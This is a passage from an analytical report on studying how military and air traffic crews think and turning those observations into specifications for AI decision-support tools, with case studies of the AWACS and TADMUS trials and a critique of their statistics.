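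On Navy ships, the same closeness helps crews catch mistakes. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins describe teams that fix a ship's position near land. Observers report the directions of landmarks they see through telescopic sights, and a plotter draws a line on the chart for each one. Three lines should almost meet at a point. If one direction is wrong, they form a large triangle, and the plotter can see that there is a mistake.

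The researchers recorded teams at work on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. The teams caught and corrected nearly all of the errors, so the final positions gave no sign of how many there had been. The plotter's triangle revealed some, and people who saw or overheard a colleague's work caught many others. Since people moved up through the jobs in order, the person who noticed an error had usually done the job that produced it.

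A tool that sent bearings straight from the sights to a computer would prevent some misreadings. But the crew would no longer say the numbers aloud, so some of the checking would be lost. The tool might still be worthwhile, especially since Seifert and Hutchins accept that being able to see and hear everyone is distracting. But a developer who has seen only the finished chart does not know that the tool would remove any checking.

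Distance has similar effects. Ockerman and colleagues note that when a team is split between sites, members often hear only silence from a teammate with a heavy workload, and they have fewer ways to take over some of it. This matters for any tool meant to let a crew work from several places.

Developers can spot this kind of coordination when help arrives without a request, or when an error in one person's notes has disappeared by the time the next person uses them. They should then ask the helper how they noticed the problem. They can also draw a plan of what the operator in each position can see and hear, and check the new layout against it. Running the same scenario with the crew in separate rooms would show how much the crew relies on being together.

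### Emergencies that nobody sees

A developer who observes a crew sees only a small sample of its work. If one kind of emergency happens on average once in 200 hours of operation, a developer has about an 11% chance of seeing it in 24 hours of observation and about a 39% chance in 100 hours.

Access to military crews is often shorter still. *A "Thin-Slicing" Approach to Understanding Cognitive Challenges in Real-Time Command and Control* (Darling and Drury, 2008) draws on three days at a control centre for Predator drones, which is not usually open to researchers. Darling and Drury think that understanding such complex work thoroughly takes weeks or months, and that watching alone is not enough. They used the short interviews of applied cognitive task analysis to make the most of the time.

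Observers see more in longer studies, partly because they have more chances to witness events that nobody could schedule. Mackay saw several near misses between aircraft, as well as power failures, which were more frequent than usual because builders were working in the control room. Hutchins devotes a chapter of *Cognition in the Wild* to a navigation team that lost an important instrument while entering harbour and had to improvise a new way of working.

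Equipment that nobody touches during the visit can point to an emergency the developer hasn't seen. Blank strips are an example. When the printer broke down, the Paris controllers wrote strips by hand. They also handwrote strips for parachute flights, which have no regular flight plan, and for late changes to military flights. An electronic system that accepted only properly filed flight plans would have had no place for any of these.

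Some everyday routines also make sense only to an observer who knows what happens in a crisis. Controllers check every aircraft in turn, first on the radar and then on the strips, even when there is only one. A developer who sees this in a quiet hour may well decide to automate it. Several controllers told Mackay they distrusted such tools because they feared that without the routine they would stop paying attention when traffic was light. They also relied on it to remember other aircraft while dealing with a crisis.

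Developers can find these gaps by listing the situations a crew must be able to handle and marking the ones they have seen. Incident interviews and simulated failures can cover some of the rest. It also helps to ask operators when a routine last prevented a problem, although an operator who has no example may have been lucky.

### Practice that visitors do not see

Crews often work differently from the written procedure, and the person showing a visitor around may not know this or may prefer not to mention it. *Adaptation at Sea*, on safety in shipping, notes that audits and inspections rarely reveal many of the ways crews adapt to poor working conditions from day to day. It contrasts treating these adaptations as disobedience that calls for more control with treating them as a response to a badly designed environment. People who expect their adaptations to be treated as disobedience have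 good reason not to mention them.

After Paris, Mackay visited seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands. Her host at one in Amsterdam said that controllers "never write on strips anymore" and gave her about 50 used strips, around 80% of which had writing on them.

At Maastricht, another host, who was not a controller, said that the controllers had moved from paper to electronic strips. Over two days, the observer saw them all ignore the electronic strips except for one student, who used them while taking his qualification test. The others explained that the strips were useless because they rearranged themselves automatically. They all wrote notes by hand on pads of paper instead. A developer who had seen only the test would have concluded that the electronic strips were working well.

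Working around the rules can also keep traffic moving. One Paris controller claimed that if everyone followed the official rules exactly, traffic would fall by half or more. Mackay did not verify the figure. If it is even partly right, software that enforced the rules would slow traffic in much the same way. The engineers she met had based their models of the job on those rules.

Signs of hidden practice include handwritten notes stuck to equipment and behaviour that changes when a supervisor walks in. Mackay saw behaviour change in this way at only one of the centres. Used paperwork is particularly good evidence because the crew produced it before anyone knew a visitor would ask. Staying long enough for people to relax also helps. Mackay spent six weeks in the Paris control room before she began filming systematically.

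Another approach is to use observers who know the job. In *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?*, Durso, Batsakes and colleagues had subject experts record about 220 hours of live air traffic control at five American centres, and identified the marks that were both frequent and important. An insider will recognise a departure from procedure that an outsider takes for normal, but may fail to write down something that everyone does, so pairing an insider with an outsider is probably better than using either alone.

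### Knowledge that the test setting removes

Developers often can't take real data out of a classified system, and realistic weather is expensive to simulate. They therefore watch crews work with invented data in simulated clear weather. Operators will not show knowledge that the scenario gives them no reason to use.

For example, when a storm forces controllers to reroute every aircraft, the marks on the strips form a pattern that a colleague can recognise at a glance. A developer who observed only fair-weather scenarios would never see that pattern or learn that anyone used it.

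Secrecy can hide knowledge in the same way. Around Bordeaux, civilian controllers share the airspace with the French air force but can see only some of its aircraft, and they may have to clear a military route with as little as ten minutes' notice. A scenario built from civilian data alone would include no unseen aircraft for them to allow for. An unclassified test of a battle management tool has a similar weakness if invented figures replace the real limits of sensors and weapons. An operator who knows that a particular radar performs badly over rough sea then has no reason to mention it.

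Communications are also usually unrealistically good. Ockerman and colleagues point out that most laboratory studies of teams working at a distance, including their own, do not simulate time zones or unreliable connections.

The effect of the setting also complicates one of the best tests of whether strips are needed. *Air Traffic Controllers Operate Successfully Without Flight Progress Strips in Study* (Koenig, 1996) describes 20 controllers at an Atlanta centre who each worked two 25-minute simulated scenarios, one with strips and one with only a notepad. An expert rated them on a standard form, and the ratings did not differ significantly. But the form shows "not applicable" for two items that matter here, the response to emergencies and the briefing of a relief controller. In Paris, strips seemed most useful at certain times, and the handover was one of them. A relief controller would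 look over the strips and the radar, perhaps ask a question, and take over within about a minute.

A developer can detect some of these losses by listening for remarks such as "normally I'd check with the tanker", or by noticing that nobody consults a source they use every day at work. Developers can also interview operators about how the simulation differs from real work, as the Atlanta researchers did with controllers. They can list everything the scenario leaves out and go through the list with the operators afterwards. Where security rules allow, they can test whether the omissions matter by doing a few runs with real data inside the secure facility.

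### Habits not worth copying

The Atlanta results still count against the view that every established practice protects something important. Without strips, controllers watched the radar for about 19 of the 25 minutes, compared with 14 with them. They also called up flight plans on the screen about 22 times instead of 6, and took 35 seconds to grant a pilot's request instead of 24. Eleven of the 20 preferred the notepad. With only 20 controllers and three possible grades for each item, the test could easily have missed a modest difference in safety, but it does show that controllers can quickly find other ways to get much of what the strips gave them.

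Later events also weaken Mackay's strongest claim, that radical changes to existing practices would almost certainly miss hidden safety factors and probably lead to dangerous situations. Digital strips have since replaced paper in European centres that control lower airspace. Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger (2020), in *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems*, observed and questioned controllers who use them, and found that recording instructions had become faster. The controllers still picked up unspoken information from the way pilots talked on the radio, and combined it with cues from several displays. So at least one important source of tacit knowledge survived the loss of paper. However, the study covered working practices, not accidents, so it does not establish whether the change made flying safer.

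Some habits are faults. Seifert and Hutchins found that the sailors who read bearings often treated them as strings of digits rather than directions, so they passed on numbers they could have recognised as impossible. Software built to fit this habit would preserve the weakness. The researchers suggested showing the full circle of directions at the sight, so that a wildly wrong number would look wrong. They also saw a risk that sailors who know what to expect would read the expected number off the scale instead of the actual one.

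Other habits are local preferences. Controllers in Paris avoided solving conflicts by changing an aircraft's height, while those in Reims admired such solutions. A tool trained on either group would present that group's preference as expertise. Ockerman and colleagues cite research in which people who got no reply from a nearby colleague assumed the colleague was busy, but took a distant colleague's silence as a sign of unreliability. A tool that learned from a crew whom to trust could also learn this bias as if it were experience.

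Militello was surprised to find few differences between nurses with an average of ten years in intensive care and nurses with an average of two. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn the skill, but the interviews may also have missed real differences.

*Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) proposes AI systems that would record experts' faint early impressions over long periods, because the documents and task logs that AI systems use now rarely include them. The proposal has not yet been tested. Experts would check the system's interpretations, which would catch misunderstandings, but experts who share a bad habit are likely to approve that habit.

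Outcomes are a better check, where they exist. The nurses' three kinds of story are a start because they include false alarms and missed cases. But the nurses chose which cases to tell, so a developer can't tell from them how often a swelling belly meant disease. The developer would need the records of all the babies, including the ones nobody worried about. The equivalent for a battle manager would be a record of every track that raised suspicion or should have, along with what each aircraft turned out to be.

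## Turning observations into a specification for an AI tool

Before programmers can build software from interview transcripts, someone has to turn the transcripts into a specification, which sets out what the software must do, what information it needs and what limits it must stay within. Developers first have to decide whether to describe how the crew does the work now or how a crew could do it, given the work's purposes and limits.

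Developers can end up with different tools depending on whether they take present work as given or ask what it is for. On the AWACS, a weapons director who sent a fighter against an intruder had to enter a "commit" command. The redesign team made the command quicker to enter with an on-screen menu. But the command is there because other stations need to know which fighter is going after which target. Software might be able to work that out from the fighter's course and the radio calls, so that the director would not have to enter anything. However, entering the command may also help the director remember the assignment, much as marking aircraft with a grease pencil seemed to keep controllers engaged.

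### Describing the work as crews do it

A common way to record how people work now is a decision requirements table. Each row covers one decision, with columns for why it is difficult, which cues and factors affect it, and how experts handle it. In *Creating JFACC Aces*, Baxter and Lunsford (2005) used such tables to design a training simulation for the commanders who direct all air operations in a campaign. They interviewed two generals who had held the job, one of whom had planned the air campaign against Iraq in 1991.

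The air commander's row below condenses one of their examples. The weapons director's row uses the same form for what Klinger and colleagues learned in their interviews.

| Decision | Why it is difficult | Cues and factors | What experts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air commander: which sources of information to use | Red tape delays some information, and commanders don't know every source they have | Information goes out of date quickly, and the commander must act without asking for more | Talk to people at all levels, and make sense of the data instead of just collecting it |
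| Weapons director: which fighter to send against an intruder | The screen is cluttered, and it is hard to tell which fighters are free | Fuel, weapons, present mission, existing commitments, type of aircraft | Work out the geometry of the intercept in their heads, adjusting it for the type of intercept |

The weapons director's row is already close to a specification, because a computer can look up most of the factors. A programmer would still have to ask how much fuel is enough, and whether a director would prefer the fighter with more fuel or the one with better weapons. The air commander's row is much further from a specification, because no one could code "Talk to people at all levels" as a rule. That advice is useful in a training simulation, where the scenario can make trainees fail if they wait for information to arrive.

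Developers of an AI tool should add columns for where the software will get data on each factor, how old or unreliable the data may be, and what the tool should do without it. The AWACS team's Nominate button, whose data was doubtful, shows why these columns are needed. Another column should name the incident behind each row, so that programmers can go back to it when they have questions.

Baxter and Lunsford report that their tables made it unnecessary to build several versions of the simulation and reduced the time spent on changes and repeated testing. Baxter worked for Klein's company and Lunsford for the firm that designed the simulation, so they were judging their own work. The tables also rely heavily on two very successful generals' memories of their jobs.

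### Describing the purposes and limits of the work

Cognitive work analysis models the purposes and limits of the work, not how people do it today. It began at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, where Jens Rasmussen's group studied the reliability of nuclear equipment in the 1960s. According to Naikar's *Cognitive Work Analysis* (2012), the group could design extremely reliable equipment, yet accidents still happened. The group examined 29 nuclear cases and 100 from air transport, and attributed about three quarters to human error. The errors arose in unfamiliar situations that no designer could have anticipated. In nearly all of them, the workers could have coped if they had known the system's actual state.

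Nobody could have observed those situations beforehand or written procedures for them, but a description of what the system is for and what it can do would still have applied. The analysis builds this description in five parts.

*Work domain analysis* covers what the crew has to work with, and why. The analyst draws a grid that runs from purposes at the top to physical objects at the bottom, and from the whole system on one side to its smallest parts on the other. For a battle manager's lane, the top level might be "keep hostile aircraft out without attacking the wrong ones". The next level would show balances, such as the fuel available in the air against the fuel the fighters will need. The levels below would show functions such as patrolling and refuelling, then what each aircraft can do, and finally where each one is. If a tanker breaks down, the battle manager can move up the grid to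 see what purpose it served, then back down to find another way to serve that purpose. The grid has some basis in observation. Rasmussen and a colleague had six technicians think aloud while they found faults in electronic instruments, and the technicians kept shifting between the purpose of the equipment and its parts.

*Control task analysis* covers what has to be done, regardless of who does it. Its main tool is the decision ladder, a chart of questions that leads from noticing a problem to acting on it. Naikar shows one for an uncrewed aircraft that watches the sea. It asks whether weather, terrain or an enemy threatens the aircraft, how much fuel it has, how far it is from its destination, whether it could and should go somewhere else, and what steps would prepare it to land. An experienced operator can skip some of the questions, for example by going straight from a familiar warning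 to a familiar response.

A task can usually be done in several ways, which *strategies analysis* sets out. One way to find a fault is to guess the cause, predict the readings it would produce, compare them with the actual readings, and guess again if they don't match. The cruiser captain in the Persian Gulf did much the same when he imagined an attack and compared it with what the F-4s were doing.

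*Social organisation and cooperation analysis* examines who could do each part of the work. Naikar lists six criteria, including people's skills, their access to information, their workload and the need to limit communication. The analysis produces a set of workable arrangements, because crews rarely keep to one. Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, describe a field study of US aircraft carriers, which have a rigid formal hierarchy. During complex operations, junior people made critical decisions without asking for approval. In a large fire department, authority moved informally to whoever knew most about the problem. Software that sent each decision to one fixed post would hinder these shifts in authority.

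Finally, *worker competencies analysis* matches the work to what people can do. It separates automatic skills, such as steering a car, from familiar rules, such as stopping at a red light, and from reasoning about something new, such as how long a trip to an unfamiliar place will take.

Designers can derive displays from this analysis using an approach called ecological interface design. They take the content from the grid and follow three principles for the form: operators should be able to act directly on objects on the screen, each limit should have its own visible shape, and the display should preserve the links between purposes and parts. A battle manager's display might draw a ring around each fighter to show how far it can still fly, with the nearest tanker inside or outside the ring. A table of fuel figures would contain the same facts, but the battle manager would have to work out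 whether the fighter could reach the tanker. Naikar cites controlled trials, many of them in industrial process control, in which such displays helped people with complex tasks.

Command crews are harder to design for than power plants. A reactor follows physical laws that designers can write down. No sensor measures what the pilot of an unidentified aircraft intends, so a display can show what the aircraft could do next but not what it will do.

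### A crew for an aircraft that did not exist

Naikar, a scientist at Australia's defence research organisation, used the method when Australia was planning to buy a new radar aircraft, the Airborne Early Warning and Control system. The air force needed to know how many people should be on board and what each should do. It had no crew to watch, because the aircraft existed only as a concept and was much more advanced than the radar aircraft of the time. The crew's procedures couldn't be written out in full either, because most of the technical details were undecided.

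Naikar's team modelled the work and looked at how different crews could divide it. One version of the resulting design has seven positions. Everyone except the mission commander can do general surveillance, and four can also control fighters. A deputy can take administrative work off the commander when the mission is busy, and at quieter times can take on another role or relieve someone who needs rest.

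The Royal Australian Air Force adopted the design, which its experts judged better than the alternatives they had considered. The analysis also led the government to change the aircraft's technical specification before signing a contract, so the changes cost nothing. This was one of several projects that used the method. *Work Domain Analysis*, another Australian defence report, describes how analysts also used it to evaluate competing design proposals for the same aircraft.

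Naikar acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the crew design is effective, or better than one produced by another method. At the time there was no aircraft, mock-up or simulator to test it on. Even with the aircraft in service, good results might come from its displays rather than from how the crew divides the work. The project shows that developers can produce a usable specification without a crew to observe, but it is much weaker evidence that the specification was right.

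### The Air Force's list of 52 decisions

The US Air Force wanted a description of command and control that did not depend on its present equipment. Its modelling staff had observed the work at major commands, including those for the Pacific and Europe. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management*, the staff could describe what they saw but couldn't tell whether it was any good. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who led development of a new model, distinguished the work "as is" from the work "to be" and argued that planners needed a third description, of what a force "must do".

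The result was the 2022 Transformational Model. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* reports that it divides command and control into 52 subfunctions, each describing a choice someone makes and the information they need for it. The subfunctions fall under battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Battle management has 13, and each leads into the next. In "perceive actionable entity", for example, the battle manager decides whether an object should become a target. In "match effectors", they choose the best available weapon system, and in "generate battle courses of action", they work out the steps needed to use it.

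The model also covers what passes between command posts. A speaker in the Mitchell Institute's *Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems* (2024) said the developers had broken battle management down into three levels of detail and knew what information one post must send another, whatever equipment either uses. This gives a software company a definite requirement to build to.

The Air Force also uses the model to decide which tasks should go to machines. In *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war*, Zall told Brown that calling battle management an art stops a conversation that science could contribute to. The Air Force hopes to have small AI programs, called microservices, for each subfunction. People would make the final decisions where moral judgement matters. The Air Force has since built and tested such tools in its sprints.

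Zall's "must do" resembles the aim of cognitive work analysis, but Naikar wants that analysis to mark the limits of the work and leave people free to choose how to work within them. By contrast, a colleague of Zall's explained the Transformational Model by saying that a task needs "specific, repeatable pathways". Such pathways are easier to program and to time, but they are more likely to fail in a situation nobody foresaw.

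### Ideal practice and inherited habits

Zall is right that observed practice isn't necessarily ideal. The weapons director who sent every fighter forward and left the AWACS unprotected was an experienced operator doing real work. But the people who define the ideal can't observe it. Zall called it a hypothesis that the model would describe battle management in 2032 and beyond, and the general in charge of his team told DefenseScoop that they still had to prove the model. An existing practice has at least worked well enough for one crew to keep using it. Developers should therefore test the model by watching crews and noting anything important they do that the 13 subfunctions don't cover.

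Colonel John Ohlund, who commanded the Air Force's battle laboratory in Nevada, had a different objection to copying current practice. In *Figuring Out the Human Side of Command and Control*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, he compared two airmen who do similar jobs but learned them on different companies' software. Each gets information from the computer the way the software they learned on required. A specification based on either airman would preserve one company's old design decisions, perhaps for a task that a computer could now do alone.

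This danger is real, but the AWACS project suggests that developers can't ignore such habits. Directors accepted the on-screen menu much more readily once its buttons roughly followed the order of the old switches. Klinger and colleagues also heard in many interviews that the best directors had usually worked as ground controllers first. The grease pencil was part of the explanation, but former ground controllers had also learned how inaccurate radar can be, and they had worked with the same pilots long enough to hear what was wrong with their radio calls. Those lessons would be useful on any system. The team didn't measure whether former ground controllers performed better, so the only evidence that they did is what directors believed.

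A developer can separate habits formed by the old software from knowledge of the job by asking what would go wrong if the operator stopped a given practice. If the only consequence is that the old program would reject the entry, the new tool doesn't need to support that practice. Comparing crews who trained on different systems also helps, because a practice they share is less likely to come from either system.

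### The links between decisions

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the model divides battle management into "discrete decision functions" and that a company can design a tool for one of them within a week. Treating each decision separately makes this speed possible, but it can also combine reasonable decisions into a bad plan.

A tool that matches weapons to targets one intruder at a time might pick the nearest fighter with enough fuel and the right missiles. But that fighter may be the last one protecting the AWACS, or due at a tanker in ten minutes with two others waiting behind it. An experienced director would see both problems, because she maintains the fighter flow while choosing a fighter.

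Doubt can also disappear between one tool and the next. If software is 90% sure that each of three aircraft is hostile, and the chances of error are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them is not:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.271

If the identification tool passes on only the word "hostile", the planning tool will treat all three as certain. Information also has to flow the other way, because a battle manager who finds that no fighter can reach an intruder may reconsider whether it is a threat, or ask the neighbouring lane for help.

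The Transformational Model was built partly because, in the words of Zall's superior, existing functions were a "black box" and nobody knew how they interacted. Its lists of information exchanges should show many of these links, but they are less likely to include information that people pick up without anyone sending it, such as the half of a telephone call that the Paris radar controller overheard.

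Klinger and colleagues similarly objected to methods that break a complex task into elements, analyse each one and then try to reassemble them. They preferred to start from the most difficult incidents. MITRE took a middle course when it analysed urgent targeting in an air operations centre. It broke the mission into goals, then listed the decisions for each goal and the information each decision requires, so a programmer working on one decision could at least see which goal it served. Cognitive work analysis can have the same problem. Naikar and Elix warn that designing the displays, crew, training and automation separately will not produce a system that adapts well, and their method for designing them together still needs validation.

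To catch gaps in the specification, designers can keep some complete incidents alongside the list of decisions and work through the whole list for each one. The intercept near Iceland would be a good choice because both the threat and the aircraft available to meet it kept changing. It should show whether the specification lacks a way to pass a fuel problem back to an earlier decision.

### When the tool changes the work

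Even a perfect description of a crew's current work starts to go out of date when the crew gets the tool. Jenkins (2008), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, calls this the "task-artefact cycle", a term from earlier research by Carroll. People's tasks shape the tools designers build, the tools change the tasks, and the changed tasks require different tools.

AWACS computers relieved controllers of marking aircraft by hand but required them to keep labels and shared data up to date. A tool that proposes courses of action would change the work again, because a crew that used to compose plans would spend more of its time judging them. The crew would need to know what assumptions the software used, how old the data were and which options it left out. A developer who had only watched crews compose plans would have little evidence about any of this. The crew may also have learned a good deal about the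 situation by composing the plan, and would now have to learn it some other way.

Developers can study future work to some extent. McGeorge, Kane and Muller (2019), in *Cognitive Task Analysis Methods in Envisioned Tactical Command Decision Making*, applied interview methods to command work that did not yet exist in its planned form. However, Naikar points out that people often develop new ways of working as they gain experience with a system. It therefore makes sense for developers to write down how the crew's work should change, give a crew a rough version of the tool early, and revise the specification after watching how they use it. The first session may not be enough, since some changes will come only with practice.

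### How observations get into the software

Klinger and colleagues found that knowledge is often lost when different teams collect the data, design the system and evaluate it. On their own project, the same people stayed involved throughout. Even then, someone has to put what they know into a form that software can use, and each form captures only part of it. This applies, for example, to the observation that weapons directors normally hold back a fighter to protect the AWACS.

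A programmer can turn this into a constraint, so that the software rejects any plan with no fighter within five minutes of the AWACS. The software will apply the constraint every time, and an expert can read it and object. However, the constraint leaves out the word "normally" and whatever exceptions the directors had in mind. The programmer also had to supply the figure of five minutes, which may not have come from anyone on the crew.

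A scoring weight is more flexible because the software takes points off a plan that leaves the AWACS exposed but lets other advantages make up for the loss. This suits trade-offs such as a longer flight against a fuller tank. It is less suitable for something an expert would almost never accept, because a large enough advantage elsewhere will outweigh the penalty. Experts also don't usually think in weights, so developers may end up adjusting the numbers until the results look right.

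Instead of writing down how directors make decisions, developers can record what directors did in many situations and use machine learning to train a model to do the same. This approach is attractive for tacit knowledge because the model can capture patterns that no expert could describe. But the model learns only from what the equipment recorded. The recordings leave out overheard remarks, and they leave out decisions to do nothing unless someone labels them. They also include mistakes and very few emergencies.

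Developers can give a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a briefing document, which might contain doctrine, decision requirements tables and accounts of incidents. The sentence about protecting the AWACS can keep the word "normally" and the reason for it. But the model may overlook one sentence among hundreds, or follow it inconsistently. The document is also limited to what people have been able to put into words.

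Operators can also give feedback as they use the tool, by accepting, rejecting or editing its plans. A bad plan may remind an expert of something that never came up in an interview. But a rejection on its own doesn't include the reason, and an acceptance may only mean that the operator was busy. People tend to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. If developers train the tool on those acceptances, it will learn to repeat its mistakes.

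Most tools will need a combination, with firm limits best expressed as constraints, trade-offs as weights, and the reasons and exceptions written down for both the software and the people who maintain it. Developers should also keep some of the original incidents out of design and training to use as tests.

### A choice of three airfields

A small example shows how much one missing fact can matter. Suppose an attack closes the home base of four fighters, and a battle manager has to divert them together. They can reach any of three airfields, but once there they won't have enough fuel to go on to another. A developer has watched crews handle diversions and concluded that they care about distance and about fuel for the next mission. The tool scores each airfield from 0 to 100 on both and combines the scores:

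distance score = 100 × (1 − distance in miles / 200)

fuel score = percentage of the fuel needed for the next mission that the airfield can supply

total = 0.6 × distance score + 0.4 × fuel score

| Airfield | Distance | Distance score | Fuel score | Total | Runways | Rank by score | Expert's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 miles | 80 | 90 | 84 | 1 | 1 | Ruled out |
| Birch | 80 miles | 60 | 100 | 76 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
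| Cedar | 100 miles | 50 | 70 | 58 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The tool recommends Ash by a clear margin. But one pilot has radioed that his brakes may have failed, and he has to land first because he has the least fuel. If his jet stops on Ash's only runway, the other three will have nowhere to land. An experienced battle manager rules out Ash at once and sends all four to Birch. The developer never recorded brake failure as a consideration because it didn't occur in any diversion the crews handled during the visit.

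The tool may learn the wrong rule from the battle manager's correction. If its only input is that she preferred Birch, it can match her choice by reducing the weight on distance. Birch overtakes Ash when that weight falls below one third. At 0.3, Birch scores 88 and Ash 87. The tool's recommendation would then match hers for the wrong reason, and it would send the next four healthy jets twice as far as necessary.

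A penalty for having a single runway is not much better. Taking ten points off Ash puts Birch ahead by 76 to 74. But if Birch were ten miles further away, its score would fall to 73 and the tool would recommend Ash again, even though the danger would be the same. A flat ban on single-runway airfields would be too strict, since it would rule out Ash for healthy aircraft too.

The specification needs a rule against sending a group to a single-runway airfield if one aircraft may block the runway while others still have to land and cannot reach another airfield. To apply it, the tool needs the landing order, each aircraft's fuel and the number of usable runways. It also needs the condition of the brakes, which in this case the pilot mentioned only on the radio, so someone has to enter it or the software has to extract it from the call. The developer can then test the tool on the same diversion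 with and without the brake problem. The tool should choose Birch when the brakes may have failed and Ash when they work.

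## Controlled trials of displays designed from crews' thinking

In the 1990s, two American projects built tools from studies of how operators think and tested them in simulators with experienced crews: the redesign of the AWACS station and the Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which followed the 1988 airliner shootdown.

Both tools predate modern AI and ran on rules and thresholds that people had written. They mainly rearranged and highlighted data the crew already had. The AWACS Nominate button suggested a fighter and one Navy module prompted planned actions, but otherwise the officers decided for themselves what to do. The trials therefore tested displays that help a crew see what is happening, and they provide only indirect evidence about software that proposes whole courses of action.

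### Two days in an AWACS simulator

In June and July 1992, eight groups of three weapons directors went to a simulator in Texas to try the four changes the AWACS team had built: circles around important aircraft, blue water on the map, the on-screen menu and the Nominate button. Klinger and colleagues wanted to know whether the changes would help directors fight better, lower their workload and make it easier for them to keep track of the situation.

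On the first day, each director spent two and a half hours on the old display and then trained for about four and a half hours on the new one. Directors had averaged 1,180 hours on the old display since qualifying. Trainers kept having to remind them to practise the new features, because they were focused on winning the war.

On the second day, each director fought two battles of three and a half hours, one with each display. Both began in peacetime and escalated to four waves of hostile aircraft, by which time the team expected directors to be close to overload. The second battle was the first one turned round on the map, with new place names. Directors noticed this and began to predict events, but they did no better the second time.

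Computer failures across the base destroyed the results of two groups. The experimenters also dropped a director who they thought had no motivation to learn the new system, which left 17 directors. Dropping that director may have made the new display look better than it would in a squadron, which has to keep people who dislike its software. Losing the two groups also unbalanced the design. Twelve of the 17 directors used the old display in the afternoon, after they had already fought the battle once, so any benefit from practice would have favoured the old display.

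The counts below are totals for the 17 directors, calculated from the published averages.

| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft shot down | 331 | 336 |
| Friendly aircraft shot down by the enemy | 93 | 79 |
| Friendly aircraft shot down by their own side | 1 | 1 |
| Friendly aircraft lost for lack of fuel | 9 | 12 |
| Hostile air strikes completed | 11 | 9 |
| Hostile entries into friendly airspace | 115 | 126 |
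| Average distance that intruders got | 56.0 | 39.3 |
| Missiles that missed (average per director) | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| Fighters refuelled in the air | 21 | 37 |
| Fighters sent back to base | 108 | 88 |

Most of the differences favour the new display. Hostile aircraft got in slightly more often, but directors stopped them sooner. The rise in air refuelling is also a good sign, because refuelling a fighter that still has missiles is more efficient than sending it home and calling up another, but requires the director to know where the tankers are and plan ahead.

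Some of the differences look larger as percentages than as counts. Klinger and colleagues report a 20% decrease in completed hostile strikes, from 11 to 9.

### How secure the AWACS results are

Only one difference in the table, the rise in air refuelling, is statistically significant under the more usual standard, a two-tailed test at 5%. Klinger and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction, because they had predicted that the new display would do better. They also reported results as significant up to a p value of 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large up to 10% of the time. The fall in how far intruders got comes close to the usual standard, with a two-tailed p value of about 0.08. Klinger and colleagues report p < 0.01 for that result, but their t value of 1.86 is too small for that.

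The researchers compared the displays on 28 measures. If the displays had been equally good, about three measures would have favoured the new one at the 10% level by chance. About eight did, which suggests a real improvement on some measures, although many of them overlap. The tests also treat the directors as independent, even though they fought together in groups of three.

The best-known result, an improvement of more than 25%, comes from one person's marks. A former weapons director instructor marked 34 sheets, one for each director with each display, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The sheets were in random order and did not identify the display. The average mark improved from 3.77 to 2.82, which Klinger and colleagues call a 26% improvement. That percentage depends on which end of the scale is 1. If 5 had meant excellent, the average would have risen from 2.23 to 3.18, or 43%. It is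 clearer to say that directors improved by nearly one point on a five-point scale.

An effect size gives a fairer idea of how consistent the improvement was. For a comparison of the same people under two conditions, one common version divides the t value by the square root of the number of people:

effect size = 3.57 / √17 = 0.87

The average improvement was therefore 0.87 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is large by the usual conventions. It would also pass a much stricter test than the team used.

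But the instructor based his marks on sheets of the directors' scores on the team's measures, and never watched anyone work. His marks are therefore an expert's summary of those scores, not separate evidence. They are useful because he knew which scores mattered most, but he was the only rater, so nobody can tell whether another instructor would have agreed.

### Why directors felt busier

Directors felt they worked harder with the new display. Their average score on a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, rose from 64.9 to 72.1. In another questionnaire, they compared the workload of three tasks on the two displays. Reattaching labels to radar dots scored 0.10 with the old display and 0.24 with the new one, and pairing fighters with targets scored 0.10 and 0.18. The score for conducting an intercept fell from 0.22 to 0.16, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

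Klinger and colleagues blame the short training, and directors often complained that a few more hours would have made them much smoother. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation, because directors found little help in the Nominate button, which was meant to make pairing fighters with targets easier. They rated the four changes from 1 (made the job much easier) to 5 (much more difficult). Nominate, the least tested of the four, had the worst rating at 2.94, close to the neutral midpoint of 3. The circles had the best rating at 2.16.

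The team also measured workload indirectly, by giving directors small extra duties that busy people tend to neglect. With the new display, directors answered 56% of the senior director's questions correctly, compared with 52% without it, but they took longer to reply. They recorded the type of intercept after 13% of their commit commands, compared with 16% without it. Klinger and colleagues list a "37% faster reaction time" to alerts among the new display's benefits. However, the averages they report are 37.2 seconds with the display and 38.6 seconds without it, a difference of about 4%, so the 37% figure probably has a misplaced decimal point.

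Directors with more than 1,000 hours improved on 86% of the measures, those with fewer than 500 hours on 60%, and those in between on 52%. The researchers had expected the least experienced directors to gain the most. A display based on interviews with experienced directors may suit experienced directors best, but each group had only five or six people, too few to establish this.

The whole project took ten months and cost about $300,000. It may have been worth the money even if the true benefit was well below 25%.

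### How Navy officers decide

On a warship, the captain and the tactical action officer judge whether an approaching aircraft is a threat and decide what to do about it. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) summarises an analysis by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller of how these officers think. In 87% of their exchanges of information about what was going on, the officers matched what they saw to a pattern they already knew. In another 12%, they built an explanation for events that fit no familiar pattern. When choosing a response, they recognised a tactic that fit the rules of engagement 94% of the time and worked out a more general strategy from experience the other 6%.

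These figures agree well with Klein's account of recognition-primed decisions. They are percentages of information exchanges, though, so they don't show that explanations matter in only 12% of decisions. An officer can match dozens of routine aircraft to a pattern with little at stake. The captain who held fire against the Iranian F-4s was weighing two explanations, and the Navy most wanted to improve decisions like his.

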